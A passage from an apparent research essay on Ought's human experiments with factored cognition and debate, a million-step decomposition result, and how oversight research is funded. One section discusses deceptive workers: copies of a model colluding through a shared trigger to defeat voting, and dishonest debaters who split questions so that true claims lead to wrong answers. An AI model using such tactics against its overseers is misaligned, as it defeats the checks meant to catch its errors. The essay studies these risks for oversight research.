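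Wentworth answered that it is hard to find out who knows what, and which part of a plan went wrong, even among people who share a goal. The startups he had worked at, with about 20 people who were mostly not competing for credit, still had plenty of coordination problems. Another reader supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic, whose members trusted one another yet spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. The negotiations mostly stopped after they began charging themselves one dollar, payable to the house, for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The price gave people information about the others that they could not easily work out themselves.

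Wentworth also thought that a large tree could go wrong without anyone meaning harm. Suppose someone far down ignores the question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives a gripping argument. If the next person finds it convincing, they pass it up. A big enough tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top, whether or not they were true. Dai's point about shared goals doesn't resolve this problem. The film-review judges had leaned towards believing false claims that came with quotations, which is the sort of weakness that would let such messages through.

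Neither of them had a measurement that could settle the matter. If Dai is right that conflicts of interest explain most of what goes wrong in companies, then we can learn as little about copies of a model from companies' successes as from their failures.

### Dividing work among model calls

Language models made it possible to test decomposition without human workers. Ought did so in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), using research tasks from its work on Elicit. Its developers wrote a program that split a question into several model calls. They then looked for the step that failed and improved it by splitting it further or giving the model more context. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo used in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% on judging how well participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about natural language processing papers.

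These gains are large and come from real research tasks. But the comparison was with simpler programs that split the work less, and people had worked to repair the divided version, partly by means other than splitting. The results are good evidence that a program made of visible steps is easier to fix, but weaker evidence that splitting alone improved the answers.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, strong models asked to write out the whole solution succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

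Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the rules, the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several calls answered the same step, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw away replies that were badly formatted or very long, since these were more likely to be wrong. The system got all million moves right.

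The arithmetic of the voting explains how this is possible. If a single reply is right with probability p, always competes with the same wrong answer, and must lead by k votes, then the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>−s</sup>.

Suppose one reply in a thousand is wrong. Without voting, a million steps would contain about a thousand mistakes, and a run without mistakes would be practically impossible. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance of a run without mistakes is about 35%. With a lead of three, it is 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes.

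This is the ensembling that Ought proposed in 2019, in conditions that suit it well. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the right answer is the most common one. In a trial that ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step went wrong both times. During the full solution, though, some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The film-review judges, by contrast, often made the same mistakes as one another. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, waiting for a lead of three votes lowers accuracy to 23%.

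The Towers of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide. The position of the disks contains everything the next worker needs, so no hunches or half-formed ideas get lost between workers. Every prompt included a strategy worked out in advance, and a short computer program could have done the whole job. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, or following a plan, from insight, or finding one, and say that they tested only execution. In early trials on multiplying large numbers, they had models propose ways of splitting the problem and vote on the proposals, with promising results. They left open which important problems can't be split.

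Ought's participants had struggled mostly with insight. The relay players and the readers of SAT passages had to decide what to ask next without a strategy known to work. The million-step result shows that a good decomposition can be carried out with almost no errors, which was far from obvious in 2019, but it doesn't show that models or people can find one for a hard question.

### When one of the workers is deceptive

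Meyerson and colleagues also expect safety benefits. A model that sees only one small step has little influence, is easier to audit, and would find it harder to collude with others. Small models can do most of the work, and they may be less dangerous than large ones. These hopes are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them, since none of the models was trying to sabotage the solution.

Voting protects against accidental errors but not against a shared intention. If all the voters are copies of one model that gives the same harmful answer whenever it recognises a certain situation, they will agree without communicating. Using different models would help, as long as they didn't share the fault. Splitting the work into small steps may also make the situation harder for a model to recognise, but a worker who can't see the larger plan can't object to it.

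The debate experiments are more relevant here because one side argued for a wrong answer. But the models in Khan and colleagues' study were arguing the side they were assigned, and their developers had trained them in ways that tend to make models honest. The researchers said it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Judges could also rely on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could have invented a story in which the wrong answer was right.

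A deceptive worker is most dangerous when it decides how to split the problem. The OpenAI team saw this in the physics debates, where the dishonest debater often broke the question down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Checking the claims one at a time would not have exposed the error. The team therefore let the honest debater challenge the step that joins the claims together, which Barnes and Christiano call a meta-debate. Ought's film-review judges had rated that step too, but the honest expert could reply only by quoting the review.

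## What the episode suggests about funding oversight research with people

Companies and universities ran most of the later studies of debate and decomposition. Ought had used money from AI safety donors to pay people to play the parts of machines. Records from 2018 and 2019 only partly support the view that this was an exception to what those donors normally funded. If it was an exception, Ought's history tells us little about how donors treat such research in general.

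### Was Ought an exception?

The easiest place to count is the round of grants in which Evans won money for factored cognition. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* has abstracts for ten projects. In four of them, the applicants planned to study people or collect judgments from them:

- Evans proposed to run iterated amplification with people in place of models.
- One team wanted human teammates to give an AI agent negative feedback whenever it did something they considered morally bad.
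- Another planned to investigate how people work together in new situations without agreeing on a plan first, and to build computer models of this ability.
- Dorsa Sadigh's project at Stanford would ask a varied group of people to compare options, and learn from their answers how preferences differ, for example over how cautiously a self-driving car should drive.

A fifth team wanted AI agents to learn from human demonstrations but didn't say whether it would record any itself. The other five projects dealt with governance, theory or computer simulations.

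So research with people was fairly common in this round, and the Future of Life Institute's grants for it were similar in size to at least one grant for theory. Evans received $225,000 and Sadigh $250,000, compared with $276,000 for Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of general AI. But only Evans proposed to test a way of supervising AI systems. The other three teams wanted people as a source of data about morals, cooperation or preferences. The published abstracts cover only the winners, so they don't show how many of the other applicants wanted to run experiments with people. According to the institute, 181 teams applied and asked for $47 million in total, and it could award $2 million.

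Other donors' lists have fewer examples. Grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) round included $60,000 to place a staff member in government, $23,000 for one person to improve their technical skills and $10,000 for note-taking software. In 2018 Open Philanthropy also supported PhD students, including Jon Gauthier of MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Such fellowships support a student's research in general, so his doesn't show whether he ran studies with people.

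The strongest evidence against the claim comes from OpenAI, where Barnes and colleagues were working on almost the same question as Ought in the second half of 2019. Like Ought, they paid contractors to argue and to judge. They even tried questions about a text from which the judge saw only quotations, before settling on physics puzzles. The two groups seem to have shared at least one contractor, Erol Akbaba, who had written up the Claim Validation strategy for Ought.

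Ought was therefore unusual as an independent organisation that was funded by donations and spent much of its effort testing a supervision method on people. It wasn't the only group running such tests, and donors also paid for other kinds of research with people.

Grant databases can't tell us much more about how much oversight research involves people. Open Philanthropy didn't mention participants in its longest entry on Ought, so anyone searching its database for experiments with people would miss the clearest example. Newer entries can be just as vague. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* records $100,000 for "empirical and theoretical research" on supervising AI, which could involve hundreds of participants or none. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at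 around $12 million in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how much of the work involved people. Grant databases also leave out experiments that companies fund from their own budgets, as OpenAI did.

### The case for more experiments like Ought's

In February 2019, a month before Ought switched to factored evaluation, Irving and Askell argued for much more of this work in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Most safety researchers had a background in machine learning, which the two did not think was enough to design careful experiments with people. OpenAI announced with the paper that it planned to hire social scientists full time, and several of its researchers had helped organise a workshop at a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences.

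Irving and Askell described debate as amplifying a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can check facts, and who corrects a bias once somebody points it out, may reach better answers with debate than alone, but a judge who likes to hear a prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. If this is right, debate helps when judges are above some level of skill and does harm when they are below it. Nobody knew whether people reach that level, but Irving and Askell thought training might help them do so. They cited Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training still improved people's forecasts a year or more later.

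They worried most that an experiment with people would make a method look safe when it isn't, because human debaters may lie badly or unwillingly. A negative result is easier to believe, since a method that fails against ordinary people will probably also fail against a more capable machine. Finding this out early leaves time to try something else or to slow down dangerous development. They also thought it might be enough to show that one way of arranging a debate is reliably better than another, since the ranking may carry over to future systems even if the exact accuracy doesn't. Ought ran a test of this sort when it compared depth 1 with depth 2, but it could not settle the question.

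The article also lists what a good experimental task needs. Ought's film-review task met several of these requirements: the false claims were plausible, the experts knew more than the judges, and the judges could trust the quotations. But experimenters also have to know the true answer, and in 8 of the 21 apparent errors the truth of the root claim was unclear. The task also fell short of providing enough data for statistical significance.

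Irving and Askell warned that these requirements conflict, because people who know a subject well may be poor liars, and each restriction on the questions makes it harder to find enough questions. They had already run into trouble in informal debates among colleagues. In one about theoretical computer science, a layperson who sat through the whole debate misunderstood the question and then believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake.

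Irving and Askell's article didn't create many jobs. A computational cognitive scientist who had spent years looking for a way into AI safety guessed, around 2022, that zero to two positions a year were open to people who run experiments of this kind. An applicant for one of them, at DeepMind, had told her that the early interviews covered neural networks and programming but not research with human participants. Her guess is one person's impression, but it fits the grant lists. Few organisations were set up to do the work, so a donor who agreed with Irving and Askell would have had trouble finding anyone to fund other than Ought.

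### Why donors paid and why the experiments stopped

The episode may suggest that donors fund experiments with people when these serve an AI training proposal they already favour. Christiano's several roles at Ought support this reading, as does Evans's abstract, which presented the study as indirect evidence about iterated amplification. At OpenAI, two of the four main researchers on the debate experiments, Christiano and Irving, had co-written the paper that proposed debate. So at both organisations, an inventor of the method helped to run or oversee the test.

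This reading doesn't fit the Future of Life Institute's projects on moral feedback and human cooperation, which served neither proposal. An inventor's involvement didn't prevent bad findings from being published either, since Barnes and Christiano publicised obfuscated arguments, the most serious problem anyone has found with debate. The records include no donor who paid an outsider to try to break either proposal. Parrish and colleagues, who had not invented debate, later ran the sort of controlled comparison that such an outsider might have run, and found that written arguments did not help.

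Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to Ought in January 2020, the month Ought published its last results with participants, so lack of money doesn't explain why the experiments ended. Ought needed skilled participants, good strategies and people to run the experiments more than it needed money, and donors could not supply those just by giving more.

The terms of the funding mattered more than the amount, because general support let Ought drop the experiments without asking anyone. One argument for dropping them is that language models were improving so quickly that expensive experiments using people in place of machines were going to lose value.

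But people remained useful stand-ins for at least two years after Ought stopped using them, since Parrish and colleagues still hired human writers to argue for wrong answers in 2022. When Ought stopped, it had just listed the improvements it wanted to make next time, but it published no experiment with these changes. Ought may have been right that its staff could do more good elsewhere, but the decision left the study unfinished. With a few days' work, Ought could have explained the decision and published the success rates of the album-review games.

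### What a conclusive test would have needed

The unfinished part was the comparison between depth 1, where the method was right on 65% of claims, and depth 2, where it was right on 69%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of trees each condition needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

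Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies. Using 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). With accuracies of 0.65 and 0.69, the variances add up to about 0.441, the squared difference is 0.0016, and n is nearly 2,200, compared with Ought's 49.

With 49 trees per condition, an experiment has only about a 7% chance of detecting a true four-point difference in accuracy. Depth 2 would have had to be right nearly 90% of the time for Ought to have a good chance of detecting its advantage over depth 1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference Ought measured runs from about 15 points in favour of depth 1 to 23 points in favour of depth 2.

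At about 32 judgments for each depth-2 tree, 2,200 trees would need about 70,000 judgments. Ought paid $25 an hour but didn't report how long a judgment took. The prices below assume five minutes per judgment, so they would double if judges needed ten.

| Accuracy at depth 2, against 0.65 at depth 1 | Trees per condition | Judgments at depth 2 | Pay for those judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2,200 | 70,000 | $146,000 |
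| 0.75 | 330 | 10,500 | $22,000 |
| 0.80 | 140 | 4,400 | $9,000 |

The depth-1 condition needs only about seven judgments a tree, which brings the total for the first row to roughly 7,100 hours and $180,000. At 150 hours a week, this would have taken all of Ought's participants' time for 47 weeks. Somebody would also have had to write 4,400 arguments. If each took two experts an hour apiece at the same pay, that would add $220,000, for a total of about $400,000. Ought could have afforded this, since it is a quarter of the grant that Open Philanthropy made that month.

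A paired design, in which researchers test the same claims at both depths, can need fewer judgments. Ought built its trees this way. The number of claims needed depends on how often the two depths give different verdicts. About 980 claims are enough if the verdicts differ on a fifth of them, and about 490 if they differ on a tenth. If the verdicts are unrelated, pairing saves no judgments, but it still halves the number of claims somebody has to write. Ought published its data, so anyone planning a new study could use it to estimate how often the verdicts differ.

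A gap of four points is a poor basis for planning a study, though. Ought chose the settings for both depths after seeing the results, so the true gap could easily be larger, smaller, or zero. It makes more sense to start from the smallest gap that would matter. A method that is right 69% of the time instead of 65% is still wrong on almost a third of claims, and few people would trust it to train a powerful system. To detect a more useful improvement, such as from 65% to 80%, Ought would have needed about three times as many trees as it had.

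Testing against a fixed target, such as the 90% that Barnes and colleagues set, costs even less. If a method were right 90% of the time, the honest side would lose four or more of its first ten debates only about one time in 80. Ought's 49 trees were also enough for this kind of test. A method with 90% accuracy would get 34 or fewer of 49 claims right less than one time in 10,000, and Ought got 34 right even with the settings that best suited its data. So Ought had the kind of negative result that Irving and Askell valued, at least for that version of the method with those judges. The result didn't show whether a deeper tree would have helped.

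### Whether Ought should have scaled up sooner

Stuhlmüller defended keeping the experiments small on the grounds that the setup was still changing from week to week, and that defence clearly holds for 2018. If Ought had taken the seven Mosaic sessions as its final design and paid for thousands of hours of SAT questions, it would have learned precisely how slow an early version of the app was, a few months before it gave up on having participants write answers together. The argument still works for the film reviews. Ought already knew what it wanted to fix, so spending $400,000 to measure that version to within a few points would have been a waste.

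But the argument only justifies delaying larger experiments. Stuhlmüller thought they would become necessary over time, and he mentioned a platform for them as a possibility. Ought stopped before any version was good enough to scale up. His reply also doesn't explain why Ought left out cheap checks that would have worked with any version.

A target would have helped decide when to scale. OpenAI's team changed the debate rules after each failure and planned to run more debates, with harder questions and people trying to break the method, only once the method seemed to work reliably. With a condition like that for scaling, a group can change its method every week and outsiders can still see its progress.

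### Four ways to pay for such experiments

Ought's problems came from several sources, and no single type of grant would have solved them all. The table compares four.

| Grant design | Problems it would have eased | Problems it would have left or made worse |
|---|---|---|
| General support | Methods that needed to change every few weeks | No fixed sample size, no duty to explain why the work ended |
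| Fixed project with pre-registration | Settings chosen after seeing the data, missing comparison groups, unpublished success rates | A method that was not ready to test |
| Academic partnership | Weak experimental design, lack of outside review | Slow progress, demands on a small staff |
| Shared participant pool | Too few trained people, judges who saw several steps of one tree | Unclear claims, poor strategies |

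Ought mostly had general support, which suited it well in 2018. If its funding had required it to finish a fixed project, Ought might have kept running relay games on Project Euler problems long after it knew that the games could not show what had gone wrong.

Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis, the sample size and the analysis before collecting the data. Ought listed it as an improvement. Pre-registering would have required Ought to commit to its settings in advance, and a natural choice would have cut its headline accuracy from 0.69 to 0.59.

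A project grant doesn't guarantee this discipline. The Future of Life Institute funded a named project, but in their abstract the grantees promised only to "explore schemes for factored cognition empirically", which would have covered almost anything Ought did.

After its disappointing study with the Future of Humanity Institute, Ought was understandably cautious about academic partners. But universities later did some of what Ought couldn't. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judge had not read. Like the study by Khan and colleagues, it compared debate with a single adviser. Using practised debaters addresses Irving and Askell's worry about people who lie badly. Even so, one of the researchers wished for more data on the main comparison and wrote that collecting the data had taken a lot of time and effort.

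A shared pool of trained judges and debaters is the least familiar of the four designs. OpenAI, Ought, and Khan and colleagues each recruited and trained their own people, and lost much of that effort when an experiment ended. A donor could have paid one organisation to keep a few hundred trained people available to any research team. With more judges, Ought could have made sure that nobody rated two steps of the same argument.

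Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very advanced system might take thousands or tens of thousands of people, so learning to recruit and train them would have been useful in itself. But permanent judges could become experts at the experiments, and their success might then show how well people do after years of practice with a few kinds of puzzle. Irving and Askell listed as an open question whether a judge's skill carries over to new subjects.

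Ought would probably have done best with general support while its method was changing, plus perhaps $400,000 reserved for a pre-registered test of the first version to reach a target Ought had chosen. It could still have dropped the experiments in 2019, but it would have had to tell its donors why it didn't want the money for the test. But a group might lower its target to spend the reserved money, so someone without a stake in the method should approve the target.

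By 2026 the UK government was funding alignment research alongside philanthropists. Its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first 60 grants from a £27 million alignment fund. The AI Security Institute, the government body that runs the fund and has Irving as its chief scientist, includes cognitive science among the fields it supports. Each grant gives a particular project £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute offers its own researchers as advisers. Open Philanthropy's *Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), a $40 million call for proposals, included research on AI systems that trick their human raters but did not mark it with a star as one of its favourite topics.
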